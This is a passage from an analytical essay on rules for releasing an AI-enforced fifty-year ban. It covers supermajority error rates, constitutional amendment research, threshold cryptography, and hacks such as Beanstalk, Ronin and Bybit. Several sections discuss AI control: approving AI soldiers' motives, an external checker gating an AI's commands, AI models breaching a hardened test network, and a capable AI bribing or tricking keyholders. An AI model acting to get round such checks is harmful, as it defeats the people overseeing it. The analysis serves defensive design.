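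Lido has already faced a mild form of this problem. It argued for keeping its emergency committees partly on the grounds that AI auditing tools were finding flaws in financial software faster than before, which made a wait of up to 45 days for a repair look riskier than when the designers chose it. The nine could measure their wait in events instead of days, for example by requiring independent teams to finish a set number of reviews before the ban lifts. But AI reviewers might finish in an afternoon, too soon for the nine to have calmed down since filing.

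## Requiring a supermajority to agree

A waiting period gives people time to change their minds, but it doesn't help if five of the nine members hold the same mistaken view for years. Under a supermajority rule, those five also have to persuade some of the other four. But a few members can then block a release that the world badly needs.

### What a higher threshold buys and costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard account of this trade-off in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine someone choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group will vote on. This person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group, fall as more members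 have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, when the person can veto anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise as more members have to agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, says that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered. Everyone would choose unanimity if only external costs mattered, and *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that decision costs are the only rational reason to accept anything less.

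Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because the group becomes less able to ignore members who ask too much for their votes. If release takes seven votes out of nine, 36 different sets of seven members could grant it, and eight of those sets remain if one member refuses to cooperate. If release takes all nine votes, every member can block it and hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in large groups these costs might approach infinity, once they included the value of agreements that are never reached. In the group of nine, some of those missing agreements would be failures to release a commitment that should have been released.

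Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or rights. A zoning board, for example, may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before it lets an owner change the use of a plot. Settling the stars seems to call for similar caution. But even a unanimity rule protects only people who have a vote, because the voters could all agree to a release that harms everyone else.

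### Error rates for nine voters

Suppose each of the nine studies a request alone, and votes for release with probability 0.3 if it would be a mistake and 0.7 if it is justified. The chance that at least *k* of them vote for release is the sum, for *j* from *k* to 9, of

C(9, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *j*),

where *p* is 0.3 or 0.7 and C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of nine.

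| Votes needed | Wrongful release (share of mistaken requests) | Wrongful retention (share of justified requests) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 96% |

Going from five votes to seven makes wrongful release 23 times rarer, but more than half of all justified requests then fail.

The best threshold depends on the price of each error. A member is 7/3 times as likely to vote for release when it is justified as when it isn't, so each vote in favour is evidence that the request is a good one, and each vote against is equally strong evidence that it isn't. With *k* votes in favour, the odds that the request is justified rise by a factor of (7/3)^(2*k* − 9), which is 2.3 for five votes, 12.7 for six and 69 for seven. Release is the better bet when this factor is larger than

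(1 − *q*) × *R* / (*q* × *K*),

where *q* is again the chance that a request is justified, *R* the loss from a wrongful release and *K* the loss from a wrongful retention. If one request in ten is justified and both errors are equally bad, the expression equals 9, so the nine should require six votes. Seven is best if a wrongful release is between about 1.4 and 7.7 times as bad as a wrongful retention. If it is a hundred times as bad, they should require all nine votes, which is nearly the same as making the ban irrevocable.

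Adding voters can increase wrongful retention if the required share stays the same. Seven out of nine and seventy out of ninety are both 78%, but wrongful retention rises from 54% with nine voters to more than 90% with ninety. Each member recognises a justified request only 70% of the time, and the larger the group, the closer its vote will usually come to 70%, which is below the threshold. A simple majority of ninety would make both errors extremely rare if the voters make their mistakes independently.

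### Shared misinformation

The nine voters probably won't make independent errors. If they all follow the same AI adviser, and it is wrong 30% of the time, they will revoke 30% of the commitments they should keep and keep 30% of those they should revoke, whether the rule requires five votes or nine.

Even occasional shared errors can greatly weaken a supermajority rule. Suppose that one mistaken request in ten comes with a convincing forgery, such as a report that rival ships have already left, and that each member then backs release with probability 0.9. Under the seven-vote rule, 9.9% of mistaken requests now succeed instead of 0.4%, which is no better than a simple majority of independent voters. Yet each member is only slightly less reliable, backing a mistaken release 36% of the time instead of 30%. Raising the threshold from five votes to seven still reduces wrongful releases, but only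 from 19% to 9.9%.

AI may make shared errors more common. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that abundant AI labour could produce deep and appealing propaganda for positions that hardly any experts would defend today. But his best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding overall. Political opponents could each train a model to make accurate predictions, examine what it treats as true, and find that their models agree. If that works, the nine could consult advisers that rivals had built separately, and delay the vote if the advisers disagreed. Comparing advisers would not help much if they had all learned from the same forged reports.

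### What constitutions show

Constitutions offer the most evidence on supermajorities, but researchers disagree about whether amendment rules make much difference. Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) studied every amendment to the constitutions of the fifty American states since 1776 and looked for the same patterns in 32 national constitutions. Amendments were more frequent where constitutions were longer and easier to amend. An equation combining length and difficulty of amendment gave amendment rates close to the real ones.

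Tom Ginsburg and James Melton reached a very different conclusion in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). In data on 790 past and present constitutions, they found no statistically significant effect of amendment rules on how often countries amended their constitutions. Some of the estimates had the wrong sign. "Amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, predicted amendments better. Ginsburg and Melton had no direct measure of those attitudes, so they used the amendment rate of each country's previous constitution as a proxy.

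Tsebelis (2021) argues in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that this method hides the effect of amendment rules. Adding a country's past amendment rate to a statistical model tends to exaggerate the influence of the past and shrink the estimated effect of everything else. Most democracies that replace their constitution also keep the old amendment rule, so a steady amendment rate may result from an unchanged rule. Ginsburg and Melton also included dictatorships, whose constitutions may not constrain anyone, and gave trivial amendments the same weight as fundamental ones.

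Tsebelis built an index of how hard the formal rules make it to amend the constitution in 94 democracies, and took the significance of amendments into account. Strict rules should keep amendments rare, while loose rules permit them but don't cause them, so the statistical model allowed amendment rates to vary more among countries with loose rules. Tsebelis found that they did vary more, and the pattern was clearer for more significant amendments. For example, India and Spain both have constitutions that score as fairly easy to amend, but India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often.

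Tsebelis seems to have the stronger statistical argument, but the finding is modest. A high threshold limits how often the nine can release themselves, but a low threshold does little to predict how often they will. None of these studies measured error rates. A country may rarely amend its constitution because it is content with a good one or because it can't change a bad one, and the amendment rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

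### When nobody can reinterpret the text

The studies count formal amendments, but a constitution can change without any. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, named after the American amendment clause, points to a large literature on how new principles can become part of supreme law while the text stays the same. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, considers how to interpret texts that are nearly impossible to amend, and he includes the US Constitution and some major statutes among them. Katz, in *Why Write?*, examines what democracy loses when informal change replaces the amendment procedure. Xenophon Contiades and Alkmene Fotiadou point out in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that it is less clear whether strict rules cause more informal change.

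An enforcing AI would remove much of this flexibility. Oren Perez's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) warns that commitments in unchangeable, self-executing code weaken the usual checks, including judicial review and civil disobedience, and recommends building in a way to release them. A threshold that works for a constitution is therefore probably too high for an AI-enforced commitment. If the nine copied the American requirement that three quarters of the states ratify an amendment, they would need seven votes to change the ban, and would have no judges to adapt it if they fell short.

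The AI would close off informal routes that make change easier, but it would not remove the informal restraint that makes change harder. Contiades and Fotiadou cite Britain, which has no special amendment procedure but where political self-restraint still makes constitutional change difficult. The nine might similarly come to regard any vote for release as a betrayal.

Countries also escape bad constitutions by replacing them. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert puts the average lifespan of a constitution at 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies. The fifty-year ban is set to last longer than the average democratic constitution, and the nine couldn't end it by writing a new constitution.

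### Weakness or disagreement

A common justification for making a rule hard to change is that people expect to be weak later. The philosopher Jon Elster developed this idea from the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would lure him to his death. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him, however much he begged. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster suggested that a constitution can bind a society in a similar way.

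Elster later doubted the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he notes that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. People who write constitutions likewise often bind others, such as their opponents or later generations, and not only themselves. Elster also doubted that a constitution could hold a society as ropes held Ulysses, since a society has nothing outside itself to tie it down. An AI that enforces the rules might provide that outside constraint, but this makes it more worrying if the people who write the rules are binding others.

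In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) recounts asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) examines the traditional answer, that people bind themselves while calm to prevent decisions they would make while agitated. But if the nine adopt their ban in a panic, a high threshold makes it harder for them to revoke it once they are calmer.

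*Ulysses Unbound* quotes a passage in which Spinoza defends unrepealable laws by citing the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel. But that story shows a drawback of such laws. Jealous officials persuade King Darius to forbid his subjects to pray to anyone but him, because they know that Daniel will disobey. Darius wants to save Daniel but cannot repeal the law, so he has to throw him to the lions.

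The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a deeper objection, which Kis (2009) reconstructs in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Ulysses is one man whose judgement fails for an hour, whereas citizens disagree in good faith for years. If five of the nine conclude after long thought that settlement should begin and four conclude that it shouldn't, neither side is suffering a temporary lapse of judgement. A seven-vote rule then settles an honest disagreement in favour of the smaller side. Waldron adds that a delay would be enough to deal with passing panics and would leave majority rule intact. Stephen Holmes, a political theorist who defends constitutional limits, addresses the same problem in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), including why a minority should be able to prevent amendments.

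Waldron seems right that a supermajority is a poor remedy for temporary weakness, so its defenders need some other reason for it. If temporary weakness were the nine's only worry, they should choose a simple majority and a long wait.

Holmes argues that a group can't decide anything until it has settled how to decide, so a fixed procedure lets later generations act together. Waldron answers that adopting a procedure is different from trying to prevent a particular decision. Holmes's argument also doesn't favour one threshold over another, because a fixed rule of five votes would let the nine act together just as well as one of seven.

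Kis's better reply is that fully rational people can prefer one procedure to another because it is more likely to produce correct decisions. The calculation for nine voters supports this, since requiring six or seven votes can do less harm than requiring five even when no voter is weak and all are equally reliable. However, the result depends on *q*, *R* and *K*, and members who disagree about settlement will probably disagree about those too. For example, someone who thinks settling the stars would be wonderful will regard each year of delay as a large loss.

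Even so, both sides can agree that a launch is harder to undo than a refusal. This justifies some extra caution, but less as refusals accumulate, because a member who wanted to see the first ship leave and dies in year forty, still waiting, has lost that chance for good.

The nine could also say that they all accepted the seven-vote rule when they adopted the ban. This answer is good at first but weak by year fifty, when successors hold most of the seats. It fails if five members can impose a ban that takes seven to lift, so adoption should require at least as many votes as release. The threshold could also fall on a schedule fixed at the start, from seven votes to six after twenty years and to five after thirty-five. This is safer than letting members vote to lower the threshold, since they could lower it and then lift the ban.

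### Holdouts and deadlock

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be amended only if every state legislature approved. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the states never passed an amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked a proposed federal import duty to help pay war debts, and New York later blocked a second attempt. The states eventually bypassed the Articles by adopting a new constitution that took effect once nine of the thirteen had ratified it. An AI enforcing the Articles would have been under orders to prevent this.

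The current threshold for amending the US Constitution still gives small groups a lot of power. According to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2% of the population could prevent an amendment. Any thirteen states can block one, including the thirteen least populous. Scalia thought amendment should be hard, "but not that hard".

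Repeated requests might reduce deadlock. Suppose release needs seven of the nine votes but can be requested five times, a year apart, and the members form a fresh judgement each time. At least one request succeeds 96% of the time if release is justified and only 2% of the time if it isn't. Both error rates are lower than with a single simple-majority vote. But people who voted no last year usually vote no again, for the same reasons. Repetition helps only if something changes between votes, such as the evidence or the membership.

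### Bought and borrowed votes

A high threshold makes it harder to secure a release through bribery but easier to block one. If someone bribes two of the nine members to support a mistaken release and the other seven vote honestly, the chance that it passes rises from 9.9% to 35% under a five-vote rule, and from 0.4% to 2.9% under a seven-vote rule. But if a rival that benefits from the ban bribes two members to oppose a justified release, the chance that it fails rises from 54% to 92% under the seven-vote rule, because all seven honest members now have to agree. Under the five-vote rule, it rises only to 35%.

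Threats have the same effect as bribes. A secret ballot gives some protection against both, since nobody can check how a particular member voted. But a briber can still promise to pay all nine members if the release goes through, without needing to know who supported it.

In April 2022 an attacker used borrowed money to meet a supermajority requirement enforced by software. Beanstalk, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar and gave depositors votes based on their deposits. Its emergency procedure let holders of two thirds of the votes carry out a proposal one day after it was submitted. The attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's funds, waited a day, and then took out about a billion dollars in flash loans, which need no collateral because the software cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it.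 In a single transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, gained more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost roughly $180 million.

The software applied the rule as written, checking how many votes supported the proposal but not how long anyone had held them. A judge would probably not have accepted this as the consent of two thirds of the depositors.

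Raising the threshold would not have helped Beanstalk much, because a flash loan costs very little. If honest depositors hold *V* votes, a newcomer needs *sV*/(1 − *s*) votes to hold a share *s* of the total, which is *V* for half, 2*V* for two thirds and 9*V* for nine tenths. Beanstalk could have counted only votes that people already held when the proposal appeared. It could also have placed the one-day wait after the vote, so that depositors had time to react. The nine have fixed seats that nobody can borrow, but the same attack might work if members can hand their votes to a proxy or if someone steals their voting credentials.

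### Who counts as a voter

People can also meet a supermajority requirement by changing who the members are. Suppose five of nine members want release. If the rule requires seven votes regardless of the group's size, they need only add two allies. If it requires seven ninths of the members, they would have to add nine allies, but they could instead expel three of their four opponents. Requiring both seven votes and seven ninths of the members would block both shortcuts, provided that the group keeps filling empty seats by a procedure that five members can't control.

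A supermajority of seats may not represent many separate opinions. In Hungary's 2010 election, Fidesz and its ally won about 53% of the party-list vote but more than two thirds of the seats, and parliament adopted a new constitution the following year. If one faction can fill seven of the nine seats, it effectively controls the vote.

Selecting successors for loyalty could have a similar effect more slowly. Shulman described to 80,000 Hours how a ruling party might use AI to raise its officials' scores on a loyalty index, until the people making later decisions sincerely believed whatever the index rewarded. If the nine chose successors for devotion to the ban, later members could refuse to lift it whatever the evidence.

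### Approving an AI's motives by supermajority

Shulman would also use a supermajority before enforcement begins. Coups often fail because soldiers and officials refuse to take part, and that protection disappears if AIs replace them. Shulman therefore wants any AIs that could enforce their will, including AI police and soldiers, to be motivated to reject a coup. Rival factions would jointly audit the AIs and explore how different principles work in practice. They would then approve the AIs' motives together, "hopefully with a large supermajority", and later changes would also require broad support.

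The joint testing may matter as much as the vote. Shulman points out that in some Latin American crises the president and congress each claimed to be in the right, and the army chose between them. An AI army ordered to obey the constitution would face the same choice, so the factions would need to agree in advance on how it should decide.

Shulman cites the US Federal Election Commission as a body that has to include both parties. At most three of its six members can come from one party, and it needs four votes to act, so neither party can act alone. But it has often deadlocked, and at times it has had too few members to act. The nine could get similar protection from a vote threshold alone. If three blocs hold three seats each, a seven-vote threshold requires at least one vote from every bloc, because any two blocs have only six.

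Shulman doesn't say how large the supermajority should be or what should happen if the factions can't agree. The ban stays in force if the nine deadlock over release, but if factions deadlock over an army's motives, the army has no approved motives, and a government that fears its rivals may deploy it anyway. The proposal therefore needs a rule, agreed in advance, that forbids deployment without approval, and somebody other than the AI army would have to enforce that rule.

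## Splitting or escrowing the keys that unlock a commitment

The enforcing AI can count votes only if it can tell real ones from forgeries, and it will probably use cryptographic keys to do this. Unlike a vote, which records a judgement, a key gives its holder the ability to pass a mathematical check. The AI runs a calculation on whatever the holder presents and checks whether the result matches. The outcome doesn't depend on who the holder is, what they believe or whether someone is threatening them.

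This is attractive for a fifty-year ban because flattery and synthetic voices can't affect a calculation. But a thief can use a stolen key as well as its owner can, and a member who has lost a key may still be able to judge whether to settle the stars. The nine members could vote on the release and then use their keys to prove the result to the AI.

The usual tool is a digital signature. The holder uses a private key, a long secret number, to sign a message such as "lift the ban". The AI stores only the matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them, so an intruder who reads everything in the AI's memory still can't forge a release.

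The simplest arrangement, called a multisignature, gives each of the nine a separate key and has the AI count valid signatures. It uses a k-of-n threshold, meaning at least *k* of the *n* named parties must sign to act. The nine could also divide a single key among themselves.

### Dividing one key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir began *How to Share a Secret* (1979) with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme gives each scientist a single number instead of the keys.

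Shamir secret sharing relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* gives an example with five holders, any three of whom can recover the secret, 7. The person dividing the secret picks a random parabola that equals 7 at zero, here *x*² + 4*x* + 7. Its values at *x* = 1 to 5 are 12, 19, 28, 39 and 52. Each holder receives the remainder after dividing one of these by 11, so the five shares are 1, 8, 6, 6 and 8.

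For any parabola, the value at 0 is three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. The first three holders therefore compute 3 × 1 − 3 × 8 + 6 = −15. They then add 22, a multiple of 11, to get 7. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one curve passes through it and their two points, so all eleven remain equally likely. The same argument holds in a real system, which replaces 11 with a prime number of about 77 digits. It holds however much computing power the two holders have, so even a very capable AI could not work out the secret from too few shares.

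According to Shamir's abstract, a split key can stay usable and secret even if half its shares are destroyed and a thief copies all but one of the rest. For example, suppose nine people each hold a share and any five shares can rebuild the key. If four holders lose their shares and a thief copies four of the remaining five, the holders can still rebuild the key and the thief can't.

Splitting a key leaves it vulnerable when it is divided and when it is used. Whoever divides it knows the whole key, and the holders have to combine their shares on one machine to use it. Anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and act alone from then on.

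### Signing without reassembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid both moments. In a toy version, suppose the message "lift the ban" is represented by the number 5 and signing means multiplying it by the key. Signing with the whole key would give 7 × 5 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 2. With a threshold signature, the first three holders each multiply 5 by their own share and publish the remainders 5, 7 and 8. Anyone can combine these using the same multipliers as before to get 3 × 5 − 3 × 7 + 8 = 2, the same signature. The holders have produced it without rebuilding the key or showing anyone their shares.

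In the toy version, an observer could recover the key by dividing the signature by 5. Real schemes replace multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but that nobody knows how to undo in a reasonable time. The holders can also create the key without a dealer. Each picks a random curve, gives every other holder one point on it, and adds up the points received to get a share of a key that no one has seen.

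A threshold signature usually doesn't reveal which members signed. This protects them from retaliation but makes a theft harder to investigate, so the nine may be better off with separate keys.

Unlike secret sharing, signatures depend on an unproved assumption that certain calculations are too hard to reverse. A large quantum computer could reverse the ones most systems use today, and it is risky to assume that nobody will build one in the next fifty years. Cryptographers are developing replacements, but the threshold versions are less mature. According to an abstract by Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo (listed by IACR, 2025), existing threshold encryption of one such type often has very large shares or is proved secure only against weaker attackers. Nine people could manage large shares, but a weak proof is a more serious problem for a key that has to last so long.

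### Leaving the key with a custodian

The nine could instead leave the key in escrow with one custodian, such as a bank or a law firm. Some software customers already require a supplier to deposit its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a good condition because the agent can confirm it from court records. If the condition is that the ban no longer serves its purpose, the custodian has to judge whether it has been met and becomes a trustee.

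The classic objections to escrow come from a dispute over government access to private messages. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Hal Abelson and colleagues argued that proposals of this kind create a new path to the secret that its owner doesn't control, let insiders abuse their access, and gather valuable keys in one place for attackers to target. They also expected a system for millions of users to be enormously complex and expensive.

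*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson and a larger group, made a similar case after officials again asked for access. It stressed that modern systems discard keys soon after use so that a later theft reveals little, whereas escrow would require keeping the keys. Intruders have exploited built-in access before. In 2004 and 2005, they used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

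The objections about cost and complexity hardly apply to the nine, who would escrow one key and use it perhaps once, in public. The other objections are stronger here, because a single key would control whether anyone can settle the galaxy, and it would have to stay usable for decades. Giving the custodian one of several shares instead of the whole key removes much of the danger.

Time-release encryption needs no custodian. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed hiding a secret behind a calculation that repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after division by a fixed large number. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. The puzzle's maker knows the factors of the large number, which provide a shortcut, and can create in seconds a puzzle that takes others years to solve.

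The nine could seal a copy of the release key in such a puzzle, so that it emerges around year fifty even if they are all dead. But nobody can predict how fast computers will become. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that was meant to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years, and a team with specialised hardware needed only about two months. If AI speeds up chip design, a fifty-year puzzle could open decades early. An expiry date in the AI's orders would be simpler, provided the AI has a clock nobody can tamper with.

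### Theft against loss

Suppose that over the life of the ban each holder has a 5% chance of letting a thief copy their key and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others. A thief who obtains *k* keys can lift the ban without permission. If *n* − *k* + 1 holders lose their keys, too few remain to ever lift the ban. The binomial sum used earlier for votes gives the chance of each outcome.

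| Keys needed | Unauthorised opening | Permanent lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 7 of 9 | less than 0.00001% | 0.84% |

Requiring every key makes theft very unlikely but makes a permanent lock almost three times as likely as with a single key. Adding spare holders reduces both risks. Adding voters under a seven-ninths rule didn't help in the same way, because each voter was right only 70% of the time, whereas 95% of holders keep their keys.

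The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, showed the problem with a 3-of-3 rule in its 2025 election. Members voted for about a month to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association as saying it required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part, so nobody could count the votes.

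The association voided the election and ran it again with a 2-of-3 rule. Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reports that it also promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Readers who commented on Schneier's post pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One suggested 3-of-5 instead. The table supports that suggestion. Going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a permanent lock about 20 times less likely but unauthorised opening 58 times more likely. A 3-of-5 rule still stops any two trustees from acting without a third, and has only a 0.12% chance of a permanent lock.

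The mistake caused the association some embarrassment and led to another month of voting. If the nine lost their keys, they could not rerun anything, because the AI would be instructed to ignore them.

### Events that hit every holder at once

The table assumes that each theft or loss is independent. If there is also a 1% chance that one event exposes every key, such as a flaw in a device that all the holders bought, the chance of unauthorised opening rises to 1.11% under a 3-of-5 rule and 1.003% under a 5-of-9 rule. More than 99% of the risk under the 5-of-9 rule then comes from the shared event, so going from one key to nine makes unauthorised opening only six times less likely, instead of 1,500 times. A 1% chance of an event that destroys every key has the same effect on the chance of a permanent lock.

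Using different kinds of device is an obvious remedy. Suppose the nine holders use three kinds of device, with three holders on each, and each kind has its own 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all its keys. Under a 5-of-9 rule, one flaw gives a thief only three keys, and the chance of unauthorised opening falls to about 0.13%.

However, using several kinds of device can increase the risk of a permanent lock when the threshold is high. If release takes seven of the nine keys, losing any three locks the ban permanently. With one kind of device and a 1% chance of a flaw that destroys all its keys, the chance of a permanent lock is 1.8%. With three kinds it rises to 3.8%, because a flaw in any one of them destroys three keys. It would therefore be better for the nine to combine a seven-vote rule with a lower key threshold, or to issue more than nine keys.

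Ronin, a network that handled money for the video game *Axie Infinity*, required signatures from five of nine keys, but this rule offered much less protection than it seemed to. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, controlled four of the keys. In November 2021 the organisation that held a fifth let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers broke into Sky Mavis, obtained five signatures and took about $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

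Ronin then raised its threshold to eight of nine. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their key, that rule has a 7% chance of a permanent lock, and it does little good if one company again controls most of the keys. The Ronin thief needed only one break-in, so someone designing a release rule should count how many separate break-ins a theft would take.

A permanent lock can also happen while every holder still has a key. In November 2017 an Ethereum user, apparently by accident, took control of code shared by hundreds of Parity Technologies wallets and deleted it. This froze about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Many of the wallets required several signatures, which their owners could still supply, but the code that acted on the signatures was gone. The owners asked for a special change to Ethereum to recover the money but never got one.

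If the enforcing AI's signature checker fails, even nine good keys won't help. A second, independently written checker would protect against this but would also give attackers another program to search for flaws.

### A key in regular use

The longest-running public example of split custody protects the root key of the domain name system, the internet's directory, which converts names into numerical addresses. The root key authenticates the top of the directory. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in secure hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three must take part to switch the hardware on. Another seven people hold pieces of a key to the backup, and five of them together can restore the backup. The volunteers and staff normally meet four times a year for a ceremony that ICANN streams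 online.

The root key is not known to have been stolen or permanently lost since the first ceremony in 2010, but ceremonies were disrupted twice in 2020. In February, ICANN had to postpone the ceremony for several days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill into it. In April, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff also produced nine months of signatures in advance.

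This was a sensible response, but for a day, one organisation could do what normally took several independent people. The nine might do something similar in a crisis, and the security of their ban would then depend on whoever collected the keys. The regular ceremonies also let holders find out within months if something has gone missing, which they might not if they left a key in a drawer.

### Signing something other than what the signer sees

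In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing any of its signing keys. Several signers had to approve each transfer from the wallet. Attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page that Bybit's signers used. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the message the signers approved on their devices gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring more approvals would not have helped if the additional signers had relied on the same page.

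*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with a related weakness. A simple program outside the AI checks each of the AI's commands against rules that people have signed, and the paper suggests requiring signatures from any M of N people. To sign a set of rules, a person plugs a USB key into a terminal, which computes a short fingerprint of the rules and passes it to a chip in the key. The chip signs the fingerprint but cannot show which rules it stands for. The terminal stays offline and verifies its own software when it starts, which makes tampering much harder, but the signer still has to trust what the terminal displays.

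The nine have an easier problem than Bybit because they need to sign only one kind of message. They could order the AI to accept only the fixed sentence "lift the ban" from these keys, and they could avoid using the keys for anything else. Any request to sign would then be a warning.

The easiest way to check that holders still have their keys is to have them sign a test message, but a holder who has signed one every January for thirty years might well sign a release without noticing. A separate test key on the same device would reduce this danger, but it would not prove that the release key still works.

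A waiting period gives better protection. Bybit's transfer took effect immediately, whereas a tricked or stolen release of the space ban would be public for 180 days before taking effect. The nine keyholders would need a way to cancel it that works even if a thief could also supply the confirmation. Under a 7-of-9 rule, they could let any three holders cancel a pending request. Any three can already block a release by refusing to sign, so this gives honest holders no new power to obstruct. However, a thief who stole just three keys would gain the power to cancel every request until the nine replaced those keys.

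### AI attackers

Wang and colleagues argue that cryptography can restrain even an AI with unlimited intelligence. They calculate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years even if each of eight billion people contributed a 128-core processor. But they assume that guessing is the only way to break the key, that keys never leave their chips, and that the AI cannot attack hardware physically. An extremely capable AI might find a faster method. It might also bribe or trick someone into taking a device from a safe.

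An attacker would more likely target the computers around the keys, and AI systems have recently become much better at this. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model failed every time. The first model to get through one of AISI's easier networks had done so only that April, in 3 of 10 attempts.

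The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits of the test: the network was small, nobody was watching it for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Stronger targets may also hold out longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none of the "Elite" ones.

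The test is weak evidence about a device locked in a safe, but it suggests that an ordinary office network is a poor place to keep a release key. Carelessness is also a risk. Models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means, including passwords and other credentials left exposed.

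If AI raised each holder's chance of theft from 5% to 30%, the chance that a thief obtains five of nine keys would rise from 0.003% to 9.9%. The chance of obtaining seven would be 0.4%. These figures again assume that the thefts are independent, but an AI that has found a way into one holder's network can try the same method on the other eight. At $168 each, nine attempts would cost about $1,500.

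The nine keyholders have one advantage over a business because they almost never need their keys. They can keep them offline, in different countries, on devices that take days to reach. This slows emergency release, so it suits the space ban better than it would suit an order to retaliate.

### Replacing holders over fifty years

A 5% chance of losing a key is plausible over a few years but optimistic over fifty. Most of the holders may die in that time, and their families may throw away a device without knowing what it is. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being lost each year. If nobody checks the keys, 39% will be gone by year fifty, and a commitment that needs five of nine keys to unlock has a 26% chance of being locked permanently. If the nine holders check every year and replace any missing keys, the 50-year chance falls below one in a million, leaving aside events that affect everyone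 at once.

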